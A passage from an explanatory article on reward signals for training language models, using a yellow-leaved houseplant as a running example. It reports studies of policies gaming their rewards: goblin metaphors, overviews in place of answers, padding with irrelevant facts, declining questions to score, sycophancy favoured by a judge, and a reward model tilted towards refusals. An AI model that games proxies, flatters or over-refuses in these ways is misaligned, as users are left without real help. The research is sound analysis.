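OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. This percentage measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. The signal was supposed to measure playfulness, and a goblin metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

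The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them makes a model more likely to mention goblins even without any reward. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

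A KL penalty would do little to stop this loop, because the starting model has already learned the pattern. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of answers, each round of reward training doubles that share, and the next model starts from the new level. The phrase would appear in 8% of answers after three rounds, though no single round would move the policy far.

Nie and colleagues found a related effect within conversations. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis directly. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the earlier turns in the training prompts, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. Correcting the reward model is therefore not enough if the prompts and example answers still contain the unwanted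 style.

OpenAI bases its account of the spread on trends during training and on what it found in its data, and it reports no run in which it removed only the Nerdy reward. But the explanation fits what happened next. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming assistant.

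## Reward signals built to measure usefulness

Hearts and thumbs-up clicks show that a user liked a reply, which may or may not mean that it helped. A developer can instead decide what a useful reply should contain and reward that. This reward is still a proxy for usefulness, and a reply can score well while giving the user very little. For example, the cheerful reply to the plant owner makes hardly any claims that could be wrong, so it scores surprisingly well under some sensible-looking rewards.

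### Rating qualities separately

An ordinary preference label merges correctness, length and tone into one choice. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the US rated answers on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The finished dataset has 37,120 samples. A model trained to predict these ratings outputs five numbers, and the developer decides how much each one counts. If annotators tended to call long answers helpful, for example, the developer could subtract part of the verbosity score.

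The cheerful plant reply should score low on helpfulness. But it is coherent and contains nothing clearly false, so it could score well on coherence and correctness, and a developer who gave those two most of the weight would reward it. None of the five attributes measures warmth, so an annotator who enjoys a warm answer may rate it as more helpful instead. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar spillover when their crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

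*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer dataset in the series, has annotators justify their preferences in writing, which captures some of the reasons that a label alone omits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also reports a keyword search of these justifications, which counted "accurate", for instance, as a sign of correctness. Words about coherence appeared in 49.5% of justifications, correctness in 49.4% and verbosity in 31.2%, while words such as "helpful" and "useful" appeared in only 16.5%. These counts are rough. Both "concise" and "detailed" count towards verbosity, so the 31.2% doesn't show which length people wanted. The search also covered only the five HelpSteer attributes, so it can't show how often a friendly tone determined the preference.

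### Rubrics and checklists

Correctness and coherence apply to any question, whereas a rubric can list what one particular question needs. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes a rubric for each prompt, and a second model judges which criteria a reply meets. The reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, and a reply earns it by avoiding the mistake. An invented rubric for the yellow leaves might look like this:

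| Criterion | Weight | Cheerful reply | Plain diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a likely cause | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains how to check for it | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Suggests what to do | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Is friendly | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids harmful advice, such as extra watering | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.31** | **0.92** |

The diagnosis scores much higher, but the cheerful reply still gets almost a third of the available reward, mostly from the last criterion, which it meets by giving no advice. A padded reply can also score well. If it lists fifteen possible causes, the right one is among them, and the judge may mark the first criterion as met even though the user is no closer to an answer.

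Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum in their main tests, although it leaves more room for the judge's own preferences to affect the score. They used this version to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the model on 1,000 others.

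| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the bare judge came from giving the judge a good answer to compare with. Rubrics written without such an answer did hardly any better than the bare judge, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. The test also resembled the training, since HealthBench scores answers with rubrics too. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't use rubrics, the largest relative gain over the bare judge was 7%.

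A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The importance labels used to weight the criteria mattered less. Training without them gave a score of 38.8%, against 37.2% with them, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

These experiments compared rubrics with prompted judges. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also compares rubrics with reward models trained on preferences. The researchers had small models write answers of varying quality to 130,000 real user requests, and a larger model listed the ways such answers could fail. These became yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. A judge model scored each reply on each question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check a requirement, such as the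 presence of a given word, its result made up half of the score for that question.

They then used direct preference optimisation to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of its own replies, ranked by the checklist or by another reward. FollowBench measures how often a reply satisfies every constraint in a request, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give win rates against a GPT-4 model, corrected here for style and length respectively.

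| Reward | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The title overstates the result. Checklists gave the best scores on both tests of following instructions, but Skywork did better on both tests of general conversation. Neither kind of test is neutral, because the instruction tests resemble checklists, and in the conversation tests a language model chooses between answers, so a pleasant tone could affect the result.

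The most informative results on usefulness are for FollowBench's content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The starting model met these constraints 60.0% of the time. Training with checklists raised the rate to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. The Skywork-trained model's replies won more comparisons but left out more of what users had specifically asked for.

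Policies exploited the checklists too. In early runs, they sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. A plant owner asking about yellow leaves might have got a summary of the topics that good advice would cover. In response, the researchers added one requirement, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. A reply had to address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and suit the context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality". This treats tone sensibly, because friendliness earns credit only where the request calls for it.

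The programs also miss some bad replies. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one reply mixed a few Spanish words with gibberish in several languages. The program and the judge without a checklist both gave it 100 out of 100, while the judge with a checklist gave it 0.

### A constitution that discouraged flattery and a reward that paid for it

Instead of setting rubric weights by hand, a developer can estimate them from preferences, which shows what the preferences reward. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave. They had a language model turn it into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models (Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS) each scored a set of replies on these items, then read the constitution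 and ranked the same replies by how well they followed it. The researchers fitted

reward = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …,

choosing the weights β that best predicted the rankings.

One item measures sycophancy. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new reply and checks how far the original verdict had shifted towards what the user wanted to hear. Suppose the plant's owner waters it daily and is sure this is right. If the model approves of her routine but blames overwatering once her opinion is removed, the first reply was sycophantic. The grader must ignore differences in tone, warmth and length, so a kind reply with an independent verdict is not marked down.

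The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma tended to favour sycophantic replies even though it was given the constitution when ranking them. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same rankings could have learned the same preference, but people could not have identified it by reading the model's weights.

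Gaebler and colleagues mainly tested a direct penalty. They subtracted a multiple of the sycophancy score from the reward, along with the score for "performative independence", which means shifting away from the user's view to look unbiased. They then fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring candidate reply to each prompt. To test the models, they asked each one to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. As the penalty grew, the gap between the two ratings shrank for all three models, including on arguments, a type of text they had kept out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

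They also refitted the weights under a sign constraint, which kept the weights of desirable behaviours at zero or above and those of undesirable behaviours at zero or below. The rankings still determined how much each item counted but couldn't reverse its direction. The results were qualitatively similar. In principle, though, a sign constraint is the weaker correction. If the rankings favour flattery, its weight will probably end up at zero. This removes the direct reward for flattery without adding a penalty, and other items that tend to accompany flattery can still reward it.

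A reward made of named items also limits how much bias it can pick up from labels. When the researchers altered preferences about job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, while the rubric-based reward mostly did not. A preference for exclamation marks should likewise have little effect on the reward if no item describes them, but it could still affect the score for a related item. One of the four items the researchers used to increase helpfulness is "care grounded in the user's situation", and a grader could easily mistake warm wording for that.

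All of these experiments involved choosing among fixed sets of replies, so they don't show whether a policy trained with reinforcement learning would learn to exploit the 89 items.

### Rewarding facts

For questions of fact, a program can split a reply into claims, search the web for evidence on each one and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. The natural score is precision, the share of claims that are supported.

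Precision alone favours short, safe answers, because each further claim is another chance to be wrong. The cheerful plant reply makes about one checkable claim, that yellow leaves are common, and its precision is 1 if the checker accepts it. A diagnosis with eight claims, one of which the checker rejects, scores 0.875.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore used a reward with three terms:

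reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the reply to the starting model's, otherwise 0).

The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to capture relevance. The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero and also penalizes short answers. The cheerful reply now gets 1/2 and the diagnosis gets 7/9, or about 0.78.

The relevance term is needed because a policy can score well on the other two terms with facts about something else. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he is an immigration attorney, that few details were available and that it could describe immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Similarly, the plant owner could get accurate facts about chlorophyll instead of an answer to their question.

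The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights. The win rate is the share of replies that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
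| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on the precision term did not shorten the answers here, probably because of that extra 1. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but gave the lowest win rate in the table, because the policy added true statements that had little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model.

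A relevance weight of 0.1 may still be too small to keep a model from padding its replies with true but irrelevant facts. Twenty true facts about chlorophyll score 20/21, or 0.95, on the first term. The diagnosis scores 0.78, and the judge's approval raises it only to 0.88, still below the padded reply. The small weight worked in training, perhaps because replies to the same prompt seldom differ this much in precision. The win rate also comes from a language model's judgments, and no people checked the replies. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that prompted chat models choose vague and flattering answers more often than people do.

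In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt five methods of training for factuality and compared them on one Llama model. Hardly any of the results were significantly better than the untrained model's. With the reward that Chen and colleagues designed, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. This run had a tenth of the published training steps, so it is weak evidence of what full training achieves. Irrelevant claims were again a problem, appearing in 36% of the model's biographies. Across the methods that gave long answers, discarding such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

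Two of the other methods show how a factual reward can favour an empty answer. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If a policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns it 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than it gets for declining only when p is above two thirds. The released KnowRL model declined most questions on a test of short factual questions, but its score rose because the metric leaves out refusals. The other method, FAITH, trained a model on short reference answers, and the model's replies to long-form prompts shrank to a single word. "Overwatering" might be the right answer for the plant owner, but it doesn't tell her how to check or what to do.

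### Waiting for the outcome

A plant owner can't judge a diagnosis until she has acted on it. *RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, therefore has evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user follows it. An evaluator might enjoy the cheerful plant reply, then learn that the owner kept watering and the plant died. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on hindsight ratings served users better than training on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high.

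This differs from rewarding a simulated user's mood at the end of a chat, as Wang and colleagues did, because the evaluator learns something that the conversation didn't contain. But the reward is only as good as the simulation. If most simulated plants recover whatever their owners do, the evaluator will still rate the cheerful reply well after seeing the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A café might fail after eight months because of the rent, the weather or a new competitor.

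*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates several ways the conversation could continue after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average score of those whole conversations, judged by the user's overall goal. This gives credit to a good question, which most other rewards in this section would treat as an empty answer. For example, "Is the soil still wet a few days after you water?" contains no facts or diagnosis. Suppose an immediate guess is right 50% of the time, and a diagnosis after this question is right 90% of the time. If a correct diagnosis is worth 1 point and the extra turn subtracts 0.1, the guess scores 0.5 on average and the question scores 0.8.

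The comparison depends on a simulated user who responds like a real one and a sound way to score the finished conversation. If the score were the simulated user's satisfaction, a policy could still score well by using a pleasant tone.

### Combining the signals

Few developers would rely on just one of these measures. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. An example based on the helpfulness scale that Gaebler and colleagues used to test their models shows why this is risky. The scale runs from 0 (no help) through 1 (vague generalities) and 2 (partial help) to 3 (help that the user can act on directly). Suppose a second signal scores tone from 0 to 10, and the reward is usefulness + 0.5 × tone. All the scores below are invented.

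| Reply | Usefulness | Tone | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, no diagnosis | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Friendly, names overwatering but gives no way to check | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Plain diagnosis with checks | 3 | 2 | 4.0 |

The weighted sum picks the reply with no diagnosis. Tone can contribute as many as 5 points and usefulness only 3, although a developer might have thought that a weight of 0.5 made tone the minor part. Putting both signals on the same scale would fix this example but not the underlying problem.

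A minimum usefulness score prevents a pleasant tone from making up for very low usefulness. If a reply must score at least 2 for usefulness, the cheerful reply is excluded and the friendly one wins, even though the plain one is more useful. A developer who values tone may accept this result. Otherwise, a minimum of 3 would select the plain diagnosis. Han and colleagues suggested a similar condition for predicted hearts.

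The minimum needs a rule for prompts on which every reply fails to meet it. If all failing replies get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from its hardest prompts. One solution is to rank failing replies by usefulness alone and place them all below passing replies.

The reward also depends on the usefulness score being right. The judge is told not to check facts when using this scale, so a confident, detailed but wrong diagnosis would get a 3. A developer would need to add a factual accuracy score with its own minimum.

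A stricter rule, which Gaebler and colleagues included among their settings, compares replies on one criterion first and uses the rest of the reward only to break ties. With usefulness first, the plain diagnosis ranks higher, and tone matters only between equally useful replies. A limit on harm has to come before usefulness, however, because when the researchers raised the weight on helpfulness for harmful requests, the models' answers became both more helpful and more harmful.

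Developers can also use each signal on a different set of prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either signal alone. Dividing the prompts makes sense there because the two kinds of question need different tests, but it makes less sense for a quality that every answer needs, as the pointless farewells of Meta's assistant showed.

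## Removing the preference for tone from a reward model

A developer whose reward model already overvalues tone can try to repair the model instead of building a new reward signal. Researchers in 2026 subtracted a measured feature from the score, changed how much each training pair counts, or altered the model's internal computation while it scores an answer. Most tested the repaired models on RM-Bench, using style-conflict cases, where the incorrect answer is more elaborate, and style-agreement cases, where the correct answer is more elaborate. RM-Bench does not vary tone, so most of the evidence about removing a preference for tone is indirect.

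### Subtracting a measured feature

The simplest repair for length is

corrected score = score − α × length.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a length penalty of α = 0.001 per character, which lowers a response's score by half a point for every 500 extra characters. The accuracy of the reward model FsfairX rose from 49.8% to 59.6% in style-conflict cases and fell from 88.4% to 82.4% in style-agreement cases.

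Nobody knows the right α in advance. An earlier method estimates the correction by fitting a smooth curve of score against length over many answers and subtracting the curve. With this method, FsfairX reached 80.1% in conflict cases, where the correct answer is the plainer one, but only 59.6% in agreement cases. The correction had apparently replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

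Shinoda and colleagues subtracted only length. Subtracting tone in a similar way would require a numerical measure of it, such as the classes LMArena used in its regression on votes.

### Reweighting the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept the existing pairs and changed their weights. They trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on 74,508 preference pairs, then sampled many slightly altered copies of it that still fitted the data well. For each copy they measured the loss on every training pair and on the RM-Bench cases. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss to a training pair is

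−covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss),

calculated across the copies. If the copies that fit a pair unusually well also do well on style-conflict cases, the susceptibility is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the style-conflict loss.

The researchers then set a target of higher loss in agreement cases and lower loss in conflict cases, and solved for the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should produce it. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. Finally, they retrained the model on the reweighted data.

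Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% in conflict cases and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% in agreement cases. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench hardly changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

The result was worse than average on requests that a model should answer but might wrongly refuse as unsafe. On these, accuracy in agreement cases dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting those weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3. The correction for length had made the reward model more favourable to refusals, which are short and contain little information.

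A finer target mostly avoided this failure by setting separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety request. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points in conflict cases and fell by 5.6 in agreement cases, but the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so these gains may be larger than a developer would see elsewhere. The calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but the weights worked nearly as well for a related model with 27 billion parameters. Patterning could in principle target any bias a benchmark measures, including a preference for cheerful wording, but Wang and colleagues applied it only to length and formatting.

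### Editing the model while it scores

Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to describe differences between answers. These tools can also break down a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, into a few recognisable features, such as "bold text". In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders to find the features that respond to Markdown formatting. They compared 500 answers with plain-text copies, picked the ten features that rose most consistently with formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. This required no retraining.

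Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points in conflict cases, fell by 5.1 points in agreement cases, and fell by about 1 point when the styles matched. Without the autoencoder, subtracting the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers also removed much of the models' information about content. Their overall accuracy then fell to between 48% and 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

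In their experiment closest to a test of tone, Sun and colleagues took 200 pairs of answers to mathematics and programming questions and added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. One reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. After the researchers suppressed the features linked to politeness, it rose to 66.0%. The recovery was ten pairs, and the test included no requests where politeness was part of a good answer.

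Shinoda and colleagues found individual neurons whose activity rose or fell with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or the overlap in wording between question and answer. They then fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so that two answers would be scored as if they had the same amount of the feature. They report that this avoids the usual trade-off, but in conflict cases one reward model gained only 1.9 points and the other lost 0.8.

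The results were mixed for exclamation marks, the feature closest to tone. When the first of these models labelled preference data, it chose the answer with more exclamation marks in 61.9% of pairs, down from 67.6%. For the other model, that share rose by about a percentage point.

*BIASREDUCER* edits only the last step of the scoring. Many reward models compute the score as w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w holds the weight of each number. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, estimated a direction C in which h moves as an attribute increases, and replaced w with

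w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes along C, and a smaller λ removes part of that dependence. The researchers prepared edits for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. For a new dataset, the method applies the edits for the attributes that influence the scores most.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's conflict cases and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. JudgeBiasBench includes sentiment among its biases, but Liu and colleagues had no edit for sentiment, and their main results average over all the biases. They also trained two policies with an edited reward model. For one policy, the sycophancy score assigned by a judge model rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with the original reward model and fell to 0.03 with the edited one, while rated quality was almost the same with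 either.

### Why accuracy falls when style and quality agree

| Repair | Features it was tested on | Style-conflict cases (points) | Style-agreement cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty (FsfairX) | Length | +9.7 | −6.0 |
| Fitted length curve (FsfairX) | Length | +30.3 | −28.8 |
| Patterning, simple target | Length, formatting | +14.2 | −14.0 |
| Patterning, finer target | Length, formatting | +10.2 | −5.6 |
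| SteerRM (six models) | Markdown, small politeness test | +7.3 | −5.1 |
| Neuron editing (FsfairX) | Length, layout, word overlap, exclamation marks | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| BiasReducer (five models) | Length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy, emojis | +8.3 | – |

The rows come from different reward models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But among the repairs with a figure for agreement cases, every one that made a large gain in conflict cases did worse in agreement cases.

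A successful repair should produce much of that loss, because the original model's 87.6% accuracy in agreement cases came partly from a style preference that happened to favor the correct answer. RM-Bench uses the same answers in agreement and conflict cases, restyled and paired differently, so a reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate in both. Both figures should be close to the model's accuracy when the styles match, which was 70.6% for the original model in the patterning study. A complete repair would therefore have lowered agreement accuracy by 17 points and raised conflict accuracy by 28.

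Some of the loss can be real, though, because outside RM-Bench, style is a clue to quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer answer was preferred in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets. If style and quality agreed in 60% of pairs and conflicted in the rest, the original model would be right 69.5% of the time and the reweighted one 66.8%. A reward model that can't distinguish a correct diagnosis from an incorrect one does better by choosing the more carefully presented one than by choosing at random.

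A developer may still want to give up that clue, because it loses its value once a policy in training adds headings or kind words to every answer.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting one feature can push a policy towards others that are correlated with it. The bell-curve model from earlier shows how. Training with a KL penalty of strength β changes the average of any feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Subtracting w × length from the reward therefore changes another feature by

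−w × (covariance of that feature with length) / β.

If w = 0.5 and β = 0.5, and longer answers tend to be less confident (covariance −0.4) and more useful (+0.3), the correction raises confidence by 0.4 standard deviations and lowers usefulness by 0.3. If length were uncorrelated with both, neither would change. The relevant covariances are those among the policy's own answers, which may differ from those in a benchmark.

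The formal argument starts from a list of measurable features, none of which duplicates the others. A feature is spurious if, on the test data, the true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. A correction is any change that weakens the score's linear dependence on one spurious feature in that data. Lamparth and colleagues then compare the best policies under the old and new scores.

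| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Other spurious features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes changes in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would count as a contaminated success. That seems too harsh.

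Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from test data alone can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every answer. They construct four cases with the same test data, reward model, correction and true reward. The cases differ only in the policy that training starts from, but each ends in a different one of these outcomes. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

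The paper also proves that measuring the true reward and the spurious features in both trained policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, a developer has only a stand-in for the true reward and can check only the features on the list.

In the main experiment, researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a current reward model. They set the penalty at 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and did four runs at each level.

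| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Substitution may not have caused all the damage, though. The researchers set the penalty by hand and did not match it to the reward model's actual preference for length, so an overly strong penalty may have caused part of the 15-point loss.

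The policy did not become significantly more sycophantic. The suggestion that pressure could move from length to sycophancy is based on a correlation. Eight models gave 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty might favour them.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the fitted length curve on five reward models. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to a set of general prompts. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores. For three of these, the new correlation was stronger than the original one. In one case, selecting answers with the corrected score lowered accuracy on school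 mathematics by 3.6 points.

The study by Shinoda and colleagues provides weak, independent evidence that such shifts can affect tone. They trained Gemma 2 on preferences labelled by a reward model, and its answers averaged 0.50 exclamation marks. When they corrected the reward model's scores for length, the average rose to 0.66 with the fixed penalty and 0.62 with the fitted curve. With FsfairX as the reward model, neither correction increased the average.

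The claim about the wider literature is weaker than the proofs. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve reported better results from the trained or selected answers but did not track the other features. These gaps leave open whether the corrections worked or failed.

The researchers recommend testing a corrected reward model by training a policy against it, or by best-of-n selection, with at least two different starting models. Developers should report correctness and any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report the size of the scores before and after the correction, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β. Developers correcting for tone would also need to measure vagueness, since a policy that is no longer rewarded for cheerfulness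 might start making broad claims that sound thorough.

### Keeping warmth where it helps

Removing tone from the score altogether would be a mistake for requests such as help with a father's funeral speech, where warmth is part of the help needed. Subtracting the reward model's average credit for warmth from every warm response can also cause errors on other requests. Suppose warmth is worth 1 point on personal requests and nothing on factual ones, but the reward model gives it 1.5 and 0.5. If half of all requests are personal, the average credit is 1 point. Subtracting that leaves 0.5 for personal requests, which is too little, and −0.5 for factual ones, which penalises ordinary courtesy. The right correction would subtract only the excess of 0.5, but measuring that excess requires separate evidence of what warmth is worth on each kind of request.

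None of the repairs in the table adjusts for whether each individual request calls for warmth. BiasReducer partly addresses this because it selects edits separately for each dataset, and 100 examples are usually enough to produce the same selection as the full set. A developer could add an edit for warmth and run the method separately on personal and factual requests. However, BiasReducer selects the attributes that influence scores most, whether or not that influence is justified, so it might remove the credit for warmth from grief support, where scores should depend on it.

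Patterning's finer target gives the developer more control, since they set a goal for each category of request. They could try to reduce the reward model's dependence on tone for medical questions without changing it for questions about bereavement. This too is untested, because Wang and colleagues didn't choose their categories with tone in mind. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier method that adjusts how much length counts depending on the context, but it doesn't cover tone. The checklist rewards described earlier handle the problem more directly, by checking whether an answer's tone suits the request.

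## How a reward signal is validated before use

A developer who has built or repaired a reward signal still has to decide whether to train on it. Four questions bear on that decision:

- Does the signal agree with judgements that played no part in building it?
- Does it respond to usefulness when tone stays the same?
- Does it remain a good guide once a policy trains against it?
- Do users end up better off?

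Passing one of these checks is little evidence that a reward signal will pass the others. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with users' behaviour, but a policy trained on it said goodbye to people who had only just arrived.

### A two-by-two test for the plant question

The usual test of whether a reward model agrees with raters is to set aside some preference pairs before training, then count how often the model gives the higher score to the reply that raters chose. This test is easy to run and detects a model that has learned little or only memorised its training pairs. It can't detect a taste that the raters share, because the held-out labels reflect it too.

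To test whether a reward model scores pleasant tone above helpfulness, a developer can write four replies to one question, varying usefulness and warmth separately. If the model added 0.8 points for warmth and 0.5 for usefulness (invented numbers), a warm but useless reply would score higher than a useful but cold one.

| Reply about the yellow leaves | Wanted rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, useful: "You clearly care about this plant. If the soil is still wet days after you water, water less often." | 1 | 1.3 |
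| Plain, useful: "If the soil is still wet days after you water, water less often." | 2 | 0.5 |
| Warm, empty: "You clearly care about this plant. I'm sure it will bounce back!" | 3 | 0.8 |
| Plain, empty: "Yellow leaves are common in houseplants." | 4 | 0 |

The reward model fails, because it scores the warm, empty reply 0.3 points above the plain, useful one.

Less demanding tests would miss this error. The reward model scores the useful reply 0.5 points higher than the empty one in either tone, so it does respond to usefulness. It also ranks five of the six pairs in the intended order, an accuracy of 83%. Held-out labels might not reveal the error either. If raters weigh warmth and usefulness as the reward model does, they will choose the warm, empty reply over the plain, useful one 57% of the time, and the reward model will predict their choices as well as any model could.

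A reward signal must also give usefulness more weight than warmth. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar condition to questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of a reward model's benchmark score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

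One plant question is weak evidence, so a real test would need a few hundred prompts and several wordings of each reply. Someone who knows the subject should check that the warm and plain versions give the same information. I would report the share of prompts on which the plain, useful reply beats the warm, empty one, since an average over all six pairs hides failures on this comparison. The prompts should also include some like the funeral speech, where the warm, useful reply should clearly beat the plain one. Otherwise a reward model that penalised all warmth could pass.

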